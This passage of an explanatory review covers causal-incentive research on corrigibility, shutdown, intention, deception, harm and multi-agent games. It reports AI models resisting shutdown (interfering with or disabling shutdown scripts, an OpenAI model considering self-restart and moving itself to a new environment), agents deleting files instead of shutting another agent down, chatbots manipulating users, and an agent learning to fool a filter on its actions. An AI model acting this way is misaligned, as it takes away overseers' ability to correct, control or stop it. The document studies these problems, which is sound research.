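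That policy is *shutdown aligned*, meaning it shuts down whenever continuing would make the user worse off, whatever the user requests. A cautious, shutdown-aligned policy is also beneficial on average, and it doesn't need constant supervision. But the policy depends on the agent being right about what the user wants. In the last column, users have changed and now gain 1 if the chatbot does what they ask and lose 1 if it does the opposite. The chatbot that inverts requests averages −1, compared with 0 for shutting down.

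An agent is *non-obstructive* for a given change in people's values and requests if, after that change, having the agent is still at least as good as shutting it down. Alex Turner suggested non-obstruction as the underlying reason for wanting corrigible agents. Carey and Everitt proved that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive for every change that preserves vigilance. Non-obstruction doesn't require caution, so a non-obstructive agent can still make itself indispensable.

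Shutdown alignment can lead to a weaker form of shutdown instructability, in which the agent obeys the requests it actually receives but might not have obeyed others. This happens if the agent is cautious, controls its own shutdown, doesn't always shut down, and remains uncertain enough about the person's values. Such an agent can shut down at the right times only by letting the person make an informed request and then obeying it.

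### How the proposed algorithms fare

*Utility indifference* gives an agent a compensatory reward when someone asks it to shut down, so that it gains nothing by encouraging or preventing the request. Carey and Everitt show that the agent's first decision then maximises E[R^N | H = 1], where R^N is its normal reward. The agent plans as if no shutdown request will come (H = 1), so it has no reason to preserve the shutdown mechanism or to avoid creating subagents that won't shut down.

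*Causal indifference* maximises

E[R^N | do(H = 1)] + E[R^S | do(H = 0)],

where R^S penalises failure to shut down. This is a path-specific objective that ignores the agent's influence on the request. Because the agent plans for both requests, it keeps itself able to shut down.

Neither causal indifference nor utility indifference gives the agent a reason to keep the user well informed. Suppose a chatbot's reward is the length of the conversation, which is 10 minutes normally and 11 if it manipulates the user. Under causal indifference, manipulating the user and then obeying scores 11, while obeying without manipulating scores 10. Utility indifference gives the same result. The chatbot therefore manipulates its users as a side effect of making conversations longer, and their average utility is −0.5. Carey and Everitt's own counterexample is similar and leaves the person with a utility of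 −0.25.

*Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL) makes the agent maximise the person's utility while learning about their values from their behaviour. In the chatbot example, obeying without manipulation and manipulating then doing the opposite both earn 0.5, so CIRL ranks them equally. If the chatbot is wrong about how manipulation works and users ignore the manipulation, doing the opposite earns −0.5. In a similar example with three possible preferences, Carey and Everitt show that a CIRL agent will manipulate the person and then decode the distorted report. If its model of the distortion is wrong, it gets −2/3, while an agent that followed the report without manipulating the person would get 2/3 under either model.

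Carey and Everitt's algorithm maximises any reward subject to obedience, vigilance and caution. If some policy meets these constraints, the algorithm finds one that is shutdown instructable by definition. But vigilance and caution depend on the person's true utility function, and a designer who knew that function would have much less need for an off switch. Carey and Everitt therefore see the definition as a target for methods that don't require full knowledge of people's values, such as having AI systems debate a plan's merits or penalising actions with large or irreversible effects. They also point out that "shutdown" needs to be defined for a system that runs an electricity network or has delegated its work to other agents.

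### Language models and policy gradients

Developers commonly train language models with policy gradients, which raise the probability of outputs that lead to high rewards. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods can easily be made safely interruptible, and Langlois and Everitt's convergence proofs cover only versions of Q-learning and Sarsa that store values in a table.

The warehouse example suggests that an ordinary policy gradient would adapt to interruptions. The gradient weights each action by the actual return that follows, which averages 0.5 for going outside and 0.6 for staying inside, so the robot would learn to stay inside. This fits the finding that A2C learned to press the button.

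It is less clear whether policy gradients create an adversarial policy incentive. Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, on a choice between three actions worth 1, 0 and −1. The environment favoured whichever actions the policy gave a low probability. The evolution strategy learned to prefer the worst action and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE averaged −0.54, slightly less than the −0.46 of Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa. Its update doesn't include how changing the policy affects which actions get executed. Langlois and Everitt left a precise account of its behaviour to future work.

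Language-model agents may be more exposed to this problem than the REINFORCE experiment suggests. Training usually adjusts the probability of the text the model wrote, even if a monitor blocks the command in it. This makes the block part of the environment, so training can favour wording that gets past the monitor. Langlois and Everitt mention an earlier experiment by William Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a filter on its actions.

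Tests of shutdown behaviour don't establish how training produces it, and their results depend heavily on the instructions. In a test by Schlatter and colleagues, models working through a series of problems learned that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown script, and some interfered with the script. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) accepts this as evidence that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations, but suggests that most of the results for twelve other models count against widespread resistance. It treats the claim that future systems will resist shutdown with catastrophic consequences as much stronger and in need of separate support.

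The Chinese organisation Fangcun AI ran a similar test on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Sztuczna inteligencja sabotowała mechanizm wyłączania. Niepokojące wyniki badań*, the model disabled the script in 39% of trials when given only a warning, and in 2.56% when clearly instructed to allow the shutdown. In Carey and Everitt's terms, only the second figure measures disobedience, because a warning is not a request. That figure is low, but obedience requires it to be 0%. Results from other experiments differ on whether clear instructions are enough. According to Digi24's *De ce refuză unele modele de inteligență artificială să fie oprite?*, the psychologist Peter J. Marshall observed that resistance disappeared in one experiment when researchers gave shutdown priority over the task, but that some remained in a much larger one, for unknown reasons.

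Agents may also interfere with the shutdown of another system. *ИИ иска право на самозащита*, a Bulgarian news report, describes a test by researchers from Stuttgart and Oxford in which agents assigned to shut down another agent sometimes changed the shutdown scripts or deleted important files instead. An analysis that covers only an agent's own off switch would miss such interference.

A case at OpenAI shows that resistance to shutdown can be hard to tell from useful preparation. 凤凰网's *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026) reports that a model working as a research assistant read in a Slack conversation that a system update would shut down its instance. It considered setting up an external job to restart itself, but dropped the idea. Instead it saved handover notes, warned the researcher about the interruption and asked for a missing access key, which it then used to move itself to the new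 environment.

Orseau and Armstrong hoped agents would prepare for scheduled interruptions so that these would disrupt their tasks less, and thought this might need a completely different solution from their own. The handover notes are that kind of preparation, but the move also kept the model running. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said the behaviour did not yet amount to misalignment, but that a model which considers and prepares for its shutdown could make other incidents more serious.

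## Intention, deception and harm

Legal definitions of intent often distinguish what people aim at from what they merely foresee. Suppose Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He foresees the loss of the car, but it isn't his aim. The traditional definition of lying also includes an intention to deceive. To apply these ideas to machines, we need definitions that don't assume the machine has a human mind.

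### Intention as a reason for acting

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) use Bob's fire to introduce a test for intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. An agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if another action would be just as good for the agent, were it guaranteed to cause the same outcome. If the insurer were going to pay Bob anyway, he would have no reason to burn the garage, so he intends to get the money. If Alice's car were certain to burn anyway, he would still want to light the fire, so the loss of the car is a side effect.

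This test builds on a definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. They compare an action a with a *reference set* of alternatives. The agent intends to affect the variables O by doing a if O is all or part of a set O′ with these properties:

- If the variables in O′ were sure to take the values they would have under a, some alternative would be at least as good as a.
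- No smaller part of O′ is enough to achieve this.

The larger set is needed when an agent has several reasons for an action. Suppose Louis plants a bomb to kill both Rufus and Sibella, and each death is worth 50 to him. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella. Only guaranteeing both deaths removes his motive, so he intends both.

A surgeon who operates on a patient with lung cancer intends to affect whether the patient survives, but does not intend the patient to die. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) therefore add that an agent intends only the best of the outcomes it considers possible. Ward and colleagues object that the agent may have no influence over the best outcome. For example, a recommender might earn the most when a user falls asleep with the app running. Under the 2018 definition, the recommender intends users to keep watching only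 when they fall asleep, which it can't cause, and not when its recommendations keep them watching.

Ward and colleagues avoid this by asking about particular settings of the model's random inputs. An agent that follows policy π intentionally causes the outcome of O in setting ε if there are an alternative policy π̂, a set of variables Y that includes O, and a set of settings W that includes ε, such that

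E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U, with Y fixed in the settings W at the values it has under π],

and no smaller choice of Y and W works. (In the full definition, each variable in Y has its own set of settings.)

The small recommender's policy π shows the polarising post, which earns 6.4 clicks, while the neutral post would earn 5. If the susceptible users were going to become polarised anyway, the neutral post would do better, earning 7.4. The recommender therefore intends to polarise them. It does not intend to influence the opinions of the other 40%, because neither post changes them.

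An instrumental control incentive requires only that the agent's influence through a variable affects the agent's utility, for better or worse. When polarisation adds just one click, the recommender shows neutral posts but still has such an incentive on opinion. It does not intend to keep users unpolarised, because if they were guaranteed to stay unpolarised, the polarising post would get even fewer clicks (4 instead of 4.6).

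| Variable | Does the optimal post change it? | Instrumental control incentive | Intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion, if polarisation adds four clicks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Opinion, if polarisation adds one click | No | Yes | No |
| Family quarrels that polarisation causes | Yes | No | No |
| Original opinion | No | No | No |

Ward and colleagues prove that both concepts have the same graphical test in diagrams with one decision, which is whether a directed path runs from the decision through the variable to utility. Here too, such a path shows only that an intention is possible.

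### How the choice of model affects the answer

In one version of the trolley problem, someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it hits and kills a man, and this stops the trolley before it reaches five other people. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show that whether the person intends the man's death depends on which variables the causal model uses. If the collision and the death are separate variables, and the collision is what stops the trolley, the person intends to hit the man but not to kill him. If one variable represents both, the person intends the death. A company could exploit this by modelling its users' clicking habits separately from their beliefs, then describing any change in beliefs as a side effect.

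What an agent intends also depends on the reference set of alternatives. Suppose a philanthropist can fund either five schools and four clinics, or two schools and five clinics. Each school or clinic is worth 1 to him, and running either programme costs 1. He picks the programme with more schools, for a net value of 8. Compared with doing nothing, he intends to support both schools and clinics. But if the reference set includes the other programme, he intends to support only schools, because the other programme would be worth 9 if five schools were guaranteed.

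The requirement that no smaller set works can also give odd results. Suppose a student studies to get good grades, which she values for their own sake and will get her a job. Guaranteeing the grades would also guarantee the job and would be enough to stop her studying, so by the 2018 definition she doesn't intend to get the job. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner solve this by adding a variable for her sense of accomplishment from good grades. Ward and colleagues keep the requirement, so their definition appears to have the same problem.

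Intention also depends on what the agent believes. Roderick Chisholm described a man who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him and accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The man did not intend to kill his uncle in this way, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was. The causal model therefore has to represent the world as the agent understands it.

This leads to a disagreement about *pre-emption*, where a second cause would have produced the same outcome if the first had not. Suppose Jones poisons Smith, but if he hadn't, Black would have persuaded him to shoot Smith instead. By Ward and colleagues' definition, an agent can't intend an outcome that it believes will happen whatever it does. Jones therefore intends Smith's death if he knows nothing about Black, but not if he is certain that Black would succeed. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that Jones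 intends to kill Smith, but that his degree of blameworthiness is 0 if Black was certain to succeed. Ward and colleagues' answer seems reasonable if Jones knows about Black and cares only about Smith's death, since he would then have no reason to poison him.

### Inferring intentions from behaviour

The causal model that an AI system uses, if it uses one, is hard to examine. Ward and colleagues therefore propose testing for intention behaviourally, by guaranteeing the outcome and seeing whether the system changes its policy. They prove that this test agrees with their original definition if the system acts optimally under every intervention and follows its original policy only when that policy is strictly better than the alternative.

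They apply the test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent normally finds a coin at the right-hand end of each level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of a trained agent, it still went to the end of the level. Getting the coin was therefore not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in many places changed its route when researchers moved the coin, so it intended to get the coin.

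Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023:

- A user who might be having a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin. GPT-4 told them to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended aspirin. This suggests that it had intended the user to get medical help.
- With instructions to make the user say "banana", GPT-4 hinted at the fruit until the user mentioned it. If the user said "apple" instead, it kept hinting.
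- When told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 first tried to get the user to say "monkey", then moved on to "banana".

In another test, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive. Or it may have recognised them, and the mention of C-4 may have made it put more weight on avoiding harm.

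The test can't distinguish these explanations, because adding a sentence to the prompt changes both the information the model has and which outcomes are guaranteed. The examples are also single exchanges, so they don't show how consistently GPT-4 behaves in these ways. A thermostat would pass the test too, since it turns off the heating if something else warms the room. Ward and colleagues accept that the definition covers a very broad range of systems, and consider it more appropriate for systems that more closely fit the description of a rational agent.

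### Deception in a signalling game

*Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward, Toni, Belardinelli and Everitt, 2023) defines deception by combining intention with belief. According to the Causal Incentives Working Group, the paper also provides graphical criteria and illustrative experiments on reinforcement learning agents and language models. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) summarises the definitions and applies them to two small games.

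An agent *believes* a proposition φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false. Belief here means accepting something as a basis for action. An agent S *deceives* an agent T about φ if:

- S intentionally causes T's decision;
- T believes φ, and φ is false;
- S does not believe φ.

In the war game, S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. S knows its own type and chooses to defend or retreat. T sees this choice, but not the type, and decides whether to attack. T earns 1 for attacking a weak S or leaving a strong one alone. S earns 2 if T doesn't attack, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

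The table shows the payoffs when T attacks only if S retreats.

| S's policy | S's payoff if strong | S's payoff if weak | S's average | T's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defend | 3 | 2 | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| Defend if strong, retreat if weak | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 1 |

Always defending is best for S. T can't do better either, because attacking an S that defends would earn only 0.1 on average. When S is weak, all three conditions hold:

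- If T were certain not to attack, the honest policy would earn S an average of 3, so S intends to prevent the attack.
- T leaves S alone, as it would if it had seen that S was strong, and it would have attacked if it had seen that S was weak. It therefore believes, falsely, that S is strong.
- S defends whatever its type, so its behaviour doesn't depend on a belief that it is strong.

The condition on intention limits where deception can occur. If we treat T's policy as fixed, its decision becomes a chance variable, and S can deceive T only if there is a directed path from S's decision through T's decision to S's utility. T must also be unable to see whether φ is true, because otherwise it would act on what it saw. But these conditions don't make deception likely. A weak S that earned 3 for retreating would retreat honestly, even though the graph would be the same.

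### Objections to the definition of deception

T's false belief is unusual because S hides its type without making T more confident of anything false. If S always defends, T learns nothing from seeing it defend, and still correctly thinks there is a 10% chance that S is weak. The definition also makes T's beliefs depend on the stakes. If catching a weak S were worth 20 to T, T would attack, because 0.1 × 20 is more than 0.9. T would then count as believing that S is weak, even though it still thinks S is probably strong.

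S observes its own type but, by this definition, has no belief about it, because it acts the same way in both cases. The definition therefore covers agents that disregard the truth as well as those that act on knowledge of it. This seems useful for language models, since it may be hard to show that a model "knows" a statement is false.

Other researchers define deception without the formal condition on intention. In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) define it as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. This definition is easier to apply to existing systems, but it leaves open how to tell what a system is pursuing. A later survey, *AI Deception* (2025), bases its definition on signalling theory from animal research and requires the false beliefs to benefit the system. It claims that systems with enough capability and incentive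 will inevitably deceive when external conditions trigger it. The causal analysis doesn't support such a strong claim, because whether deception benefits a system depends on the payoffs and on the other agent's response.

Sahbane and colleagues compared two ways of preventing deception. A path-specific objective trains S as though its choice had no effect on T's decision. *Shielding* starts with a policy known to be honest and replaces it only with better policies that pass a test for deception. In the war game, both methods produced the best honest policy.

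In the second game, S reports one of three possible values for a hidden variable, and T then bets on the true value. S usually gains when T is right, but 10% of the time it can gain more by misleading T. T should still follow S's reports, since it will be right at least 90% of the time. Shielding again found the best honest policy. The path-specific objective removed the incentive to influence T, even by informing it truthfully. The agent with this objective learned nothing, because influencing T was its only way to earn utility.

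These experiments show that the definition can guide training when designers know the whole game. The shield tested every possible setting of the random inputs, needed an honest starting policy, and assumed that T's policy was fixed. The two games were also simple enough to solve without any training.

### Counterfactual harm

An agent can do harm without intending to or deceiving anyone. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) compares two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients.

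| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Cures 60%, does nothing for 40% | Cures 80%, kills 20% |
| Patients who recover | 80% | 80% |
| Recover, but would have died untreated | 30% | 40% |
| Die, but would have recovered untreated | 0% | 10% |

An agent that maximises survival is indifferent between the treatments. Doctors prefer treatment 1, because nobody dies of it who would otherwise have lived.

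Richens and colleagues base their definition on the *counterfactual comparative account*, which they describe as the most widely accepted account of harm. By this account, an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. If action a in context x leads to outcome y, its harm relative to a default action ā is

h(a, x, y) = E[max(0, U(ā, x, Y_ā) − U(a, x, y)) | a, x, y],

where U is the affected person's utility and Y_ā is the outcome that the default would have produced. Benefit is the same with the two utilities swapped. If recovery is worth 1 and death 0, and the default is no treatment, the expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. For a patient who has died after treatment 2, the harm is 0.5, because half of such patients would have lived.

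Expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the gain in expected utility over the default. Here the gain is 0.3 for both treatments (0.3 − 0 for treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 for treatment 2). Maximising expected utility therefore treats a unit of harm as no worse than a missed unit of benefit. To make an agent *harm-averse*, Richens and colleagues penalise harm h by maximising U − λh, with λ > 0.

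Harm aversion differs from risk aversion. Suppose Alice's investment has an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, add a guaranteed $10, or cancel it and return her $80. The table shows what each kind of assistant does.

| What the assistant maximises | What it does |
|---|---|
| Expected return | Multiplies the investment by 20 |
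| Expected return minus a penalty for variance | Multiplies the investment or cancels it, but never adds the $10 |
| Expected return minus λ times expected harm | Multiplies the investment by 20 if λ is below about 12, and otherwise adds the $10 |

Adding $10 always leaves Alice better off. The risk-averse assistant still prefers to cancel her investment if it penalizes variance heavily enough, because the penalty includes market fluctuations under every action that leaves her invested. The harm-averse assistant penalizes only losses that its own action causes.

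Richens and colleagues also calculated doses of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic, from a model fitted to randomised trial data. The dose that reduced symptoms most on average was 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 100, the best dose was 17.3 mg. Lowering the dose enough to halve the expected harm reduced the average improvement by only 0.2%, and lowering it enough to cut the harm by 90% reduced the improvement by 2%. These figures depend on the model's assumptions about how the same patient would have responded without the drug, which can't be tested in a trial that gives each patient only one dose.

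### Objectives that become harmful when conditions change

Richens and colleagues prove that a designer cannot reliably penalise harm without using counterfactuals, for example by giving a worse score to deaths after treatment 2. They call an objective *factual* if it depends only on the context, the action and what happened. An action is *strictly harmful* if another action would give the person at least as much expected utility with less expected harm.

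The theorem requires a default action and two others, where the best outcome of each action is better for the person than the worst outcome of either of the others. Then, for every factual objective, the way actions lead to outcomes can change so that some policy that maximises the objective is strictly harmful, even if the agent retrains after the change.

For example, suppose the objective for choosing between the two treatments counts recovery as 1, death after treatment 1 as 0, and death after treatment 2 as −0.5. Treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7, so the agent chooses treatment 1. Now suppose that, in a new population, treatment 1 cures 80% of patients and kills 20%, while treatment 2 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest. Both treatments still have a recovery rate of 80%, so their scores don't change. The agent keeps choosing treatment 1, which now has an expected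 harm of 0.1.

In the drug example, an objective that penalises variance as well as rewarding improvement leads to a lower, safer dose. But if untreated patients' symptoms started to vary widely and the drug reduced this variation, the same objective would lead to a dose that does more harm and brings less improvement.

Maximising U − λh never leads to a strictly harmful policy, whatever the conditions. But the agent has to know the structural causal model for the new conditions, and it could not learn from recovery rates alone that the treatments had swapped effects. It could conclude only that each treatment's expected harm is between 0 and 0.2, because the 20% who die might all have died anyway or might all have recovered. Richens and colleagues suggest using upper bounds on harm when the model is unknown. The theorem establishes only that a harmful change in conditions exists, not that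 it is likely.

### Omission, pre-emption and the choice of default

If Alice doesn't give Bob a set of golf clubs, he is worse off than if she had. Most people would say that she has failed to benefit him, not harmed him. This is the *omission problem* for counterfactual accounts of harm. Richens and colleagues solve it by making "no gift" the default, so that Alice's harm is zero. If she were a shop assistant and Bob had already paid for the clubs, the default would be to hand them over, and keeping them would harm him.

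The default can completely change the answer, as these cases show. The patient dies in each one.

| What happened | Default action | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| A bystander gave no treatment | No treatment | 0 |
| A doctor who should have given treatment 1 gave none | Treatment 1 | 0.6 |
| A doctor gave treatment 2 | No treatment | 0.5 |
| A doctor gave treatment 2 | Treatment 2, the standard treatment | 0 |

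Richens and colleagues don't provide a general way to choose the default. They argue that questions about harm are ambiguous without a default, just as asking whether a treatment is effective makes no sense without a comparison. This is convincing as a point about language, but a developer can still make a system appear harmless by choosing a poor default, such as the behaviour of its existing product.

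Pre-emption causes a different problem. Suppose Alice steals Bob's clubs, and Eve would have stolen them a moment later if Alice hadn't. Bob would have lost the clubs anyway, so the formula assigns Alice no harm. Richens and colleagues suggest also measuring *path-specific harm*, which keeps Eve's behaviour fixed as it actually was. Eve didn't steal the clubs, so in this comparison Bob would have kept them if Alice hadn't taken them, which means Alice harmed him.

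But the path-specific measure isn't always the right one. Suppose Alice steals $1 from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing $2. In another case, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who can't save him, shoots him to spare him the pain. The causal models are identical, but people tend to think that Alice harms Bob only in the first case. Richens and colleagues use path-specific harm for the theft and total harm for the shooting, because Alice shot Bob to stop Eve from torturing him. The formula doesn't determine which measure to use, and their reason for choosing depends on Alice's intention.

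Beckers, Chockler and Halpern propose a rival account based on *actual causation* in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022). In the version in *Quantifying Harm* (2022), doing a instead of a′ causes outcome o instead of o′ if switching to a′ would produce o′, possibly with some other variables held at their actual values. According to Richens and colleagues, the account counts an action as harmful if it causes o instead of o′, the utility of o is below some default level, and o′ would have been better. This deals with the stolen clubs directly, because we can hold fixed the fact that Eve did not steal them.

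Richens and colleagues reply that this freedom to hold variables fixed produces false accusations. In their example, an officer doesn't try to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier. If the officer had tried, a second sharpshooter would have killed the soldier instead. If we hold fixed that the second sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have succeeded, so under the rival account the officer harmed the soldier. They add that the numerical version of that account attributes harm to treatment 1, because some patients who die after it would have survived treatment 2. Both accounts need a judgement from outside the model, about either the default action and the relevant paths or the default level of utility.

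### Beliefs about harm that behaviour does not reveal

Even if we agree on what harm is, we may be unable to tell whether an agent believes it is causing harm. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, define an agent's belief as a probabilistic statement that follows from its internal causal model. They consider agents that act optimally according to this model and correctly predict the effects of their decisions in the environment where we observe them. They conclude that observers can't infer from behaviour alone how harmful or fair such an agent believes its decisions are.

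For example, an agent that cares only about recovery might know that 80% of patients recover after either treatment. It would make the same choices whether it believed that treatment 2 kills nobody who would otherwise have lived, or that everyone who dies after treatment 2 would otherwise have lived.

This is consistent with Ward and colleagues' proof that behaviour can reveal intentions, which assumes that we know the agent's policy under every intervention. Bellot and colleagues ask instead what we can learn from the environments we have observed. The definition of belief in the war game also avoids the problem, because it counts only beliefs that affect what the agent does. By that definition, an agent that cares only about recovery has no beliefs about harm, even if its internal model predicts who will die because of the treatment. Bellot and colleagues think their results help justify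 work on designing and inferring the world models that AI systems use.

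## Several agents, and telling which parts of a system are agents

The analysis of the war game holds T's policy fixed, but a real opponent can change its policy when circumstances change. To predict what happens then, we need a model in which both sides choose their policies.

### Games as causal diagrams

Koller and Milch introduced multi-agent influence diagrams, which assign each decision node and each utility node to one of the agents. Every agent picks a policy to maximise the expected sum of its own utility nodes. The policies form a *Nash equilibrium* if no agent could do better by changing only its own policy.

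The arrows in Koller and Milch's diagrams only have to get the probabilities right. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, make them causal. Their *structural causal game* extends a structural causal influence model to several agents, and it becomes an ordinary structural causal model once each agent has chosen a policy. (The agent that protects its reward function from correction, which Everitt and colleagues treated as a series of agents with different utilities, fits this form.)

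In a 2021 paper, Hammond and several of the same co-authors had used the diagrams to rule out empty threats. Suppose a customer threatens to buy a product only at half price, although she wants it enough to pay in full. Once she has seen the price, her choice is a problem we can solve by itself, called a *subgame*, and she does best to buy. The threat is therefore not credible. A game tree for the same situation may contain no such subgame, because she doesn't know how much stock the shop has and the tree has to keep those possibilities together. Hammond and colleagues show that diagrams often contain more subgames than the matching trees, which rules out more empty threats and makes equilibria faster to compute.

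### Learning of a change before or after choosing a policy

Hammond and colleagues' running example is a job market. A worker is either hard-working or lazy and decides whether to go to university. A firm's hiring system sees whether the worker has a degree, but not how hard they work, and decides whether to offer them a job.

| Worker | Firm's decision | Worker's payoff without a degree | Worker's payoff with a degree | Firm's payoff |
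|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-working | Hire | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Hard-working | Reject | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Lazy | Hire | 5 | 3 | −2 |
| Lazy | Reject | 0 | −2 | 0 |

Suppose half of all workers are hard-working. If the firm can't learn anything about workers from their degrees, it earns 0.5 on average by hiring and −0.5 by rejecting. In one equilibrium, the firm hires everyone and nobody goes to university. In another, the firm hires only graduates and everyone goes. The firm earns 0.5 on average in both.

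Now suppose the government starts deciding who goes to university, and sends all the hard-working people and none of the lazy ones. A degree then shows that someone is hard-working. Whether this helps the firm depends on when it finds out. After a *post-policy* intervention, the firm keeps the hiring policy it already had. After a *pre-policy* intervention, it knows about the change when it chooses its policy, so it hires only graduates.

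| Equilibrium before the change | Firm's and worker's average payoffs, post-policy | Firm's and worker's average payoffs, pre-policy |
|---|---|---|
| Firm hires everyone, nobody studies | 0.5 and 4.5 | 1.5 and 2 |
| Firm hires only graduates, everyone studies | 1.5 and 2 | 1.5 and 2 |

In the first row, a firm that doesn't know about the change gains nothing from it, and lazy workers keep their jobs. In the second row, the firm was already using the right rule for the new situation, so the timing makes no difference. We therefore can't give a single answer to "What would happen if the government chose who went to university?" until we say what the firm knows and which equilibrium we started from. Hammond and colleagues deal with the uncertainty about the starting equilibrium by asking whether something holds in every equilibrium.

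### Mechanised causal graphs

An ordinary influence diagram can't show this difference, because its arrows show what the firm observes about each worker but not what the firm's *policy* depends on. A *mechanised causal graph* adds a second node for every variable, called its mechanism. A decision's mechanism is its decision rule. The mechanism of any other variable is the function or the probabilities that generate it from its direct causes.

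An arrow from a mechanism to a rule means that the rule would change if the mechanism did. In the job market, the firm's hiring rule depends on the proportion of hard-working people and on the workers' rule for going to university. If the workers' rule stays the same, the hiring rule does not depend on how much workers dislike studying, because that dislike affects the firm only through what workers do. If both sides respond optimally to each other, each side's rule depends on the other's, so the arrows form a loop. The graph allows such loops, and each consistent solution is an equilibrium.

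A post-policy intervention changes an ordinary variable without changing any mechanism. For a system that learns by trial and error, this means changing something in a single episode after training has finished. A pre-policy intervention changes a mechanism, and the agents can adapt their rules in response. For the same system, this means making the same change in every episode so that the system can learn from it.

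Causal models usually assume that mechanisms are independent, so changing one does not change the others. This assumption is reasonable for the effect of altitude on temperature, but not for a firm's hiring policy.

Hammond and colleagues assume that all the agents know the numbers that define the game, but allow agents to be imperfectly rational, for example by settling for any policy within some margin of the best. Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, build on this work to model an agent whose memory and attention are limited and take resources to use. Their models cover only one agent so far, but they plan to extend them to several.

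### A causal definition of an agent

To draw any of these diagrams, someone must first decide which nodes are decisions. This is easy for a worker and a firm, but harder for a machine-learning system with several parts that train each other. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test based on defining an agent as a system that would choose a different policy if its actions had different effects.

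A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would set a different price if customers cared more about cost. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is also well suited to reducing the flow of water, but it isn't an agent, because its shape would be the same if the pipe were wider.

Whether something counts as an agent sometimes depends on where we draw the boundary of the system. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, an installed thermostat would still turn it on when the room got cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the heater, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, a policy that stops learning after training is generally not an agent by this definition, while the training process that produced it is. Kenton and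 colleagues regard this as an insight, since simple agents often get their aims from whatever created them. But it is a problem for anyone who wants to know whether a finished model will pursue a goal in new surroundings, because the test may identify only the training process as an agent.

### Finding the agents in an actor-critic system

Kenton and colleagues turn the definition into an algorithm and apply it to a small actor-critic system, the design in which an actor learns to please a critic and the critic learns to predict reward. The system has six variables:

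- A is the actor's action.
- S is the resulting state, and R is the reward for that state.
- Q is the critic's list of predictions, one for each action.
- Y is the critic's prediction for the action the actor takes, so Y = Q(A).
- W = −(R − Y)² measures how accurate that prediction was.

Suppose there are two actions, staying, which earns a reward of 1, and going, which earns 3. A good critic lists these rewards correctly, and the actor goes. The algorithm starts with only the variables, their mechanisms and the results of experiments on them, not this description of the parts.

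**Finding the arrows.** For each pair of nodes, we hold all the others fixed and change one of the pair. If the other changes in response, we draw an arrow to it from the node we changed. Suppose we swap the effects of the actions, so that going now earns 1, and hold the actor's rule at "go". The critic's prediction for going falls from 3 to 1, so there is an arrow from the mechanism of S to the critic's rule. If we hold the critic's list fixed instead, the actor still finds 3 next to "go" and goes, so there is no arrow from the mechanism of S to the actor's rule. The actor changes when the critic's list changes, so the state affects the actor only through the critic.

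**Terminal arrows.** Some of these arrows are terminal, meaning that they exist because an agent cares about a variable for its own sake. Others exist because the variable leads to something else that matters. To separate them, we cut the variable off from everything it affects, then change its mechanism again and see whether the agent's rule still responds. If we stop the accuracy score W from depending on the reward R, changing how R works no longer affects the critic, so R mattered only as a means. W has no effects to cut, and redefining it to favour predictions of twice the reward raises the critic's prediction for going to 6, so the arrow from W is terminal.

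A second check tests whether the rule responds because of the decision's effects. If we cut the critic's list off from Y, the critic can no longer affect W, and its rule stops responding. An arrow that passes both checks is called *terminal*.

The table gives the results for the whole system.

| Mechanism we change | Does the critic's rule respond? | Does the actor's rule respond? |
|---|---|---|
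| State, S | Yes | No |
| Reward, R | Yes | No |
| Prediction for the chosen action, Y | Yes | Yes, terminal |
| Accuracy, W | Yes, terminal | No |
| Critic's rule | – | Yes |
| Actor's rule | Yes | – |

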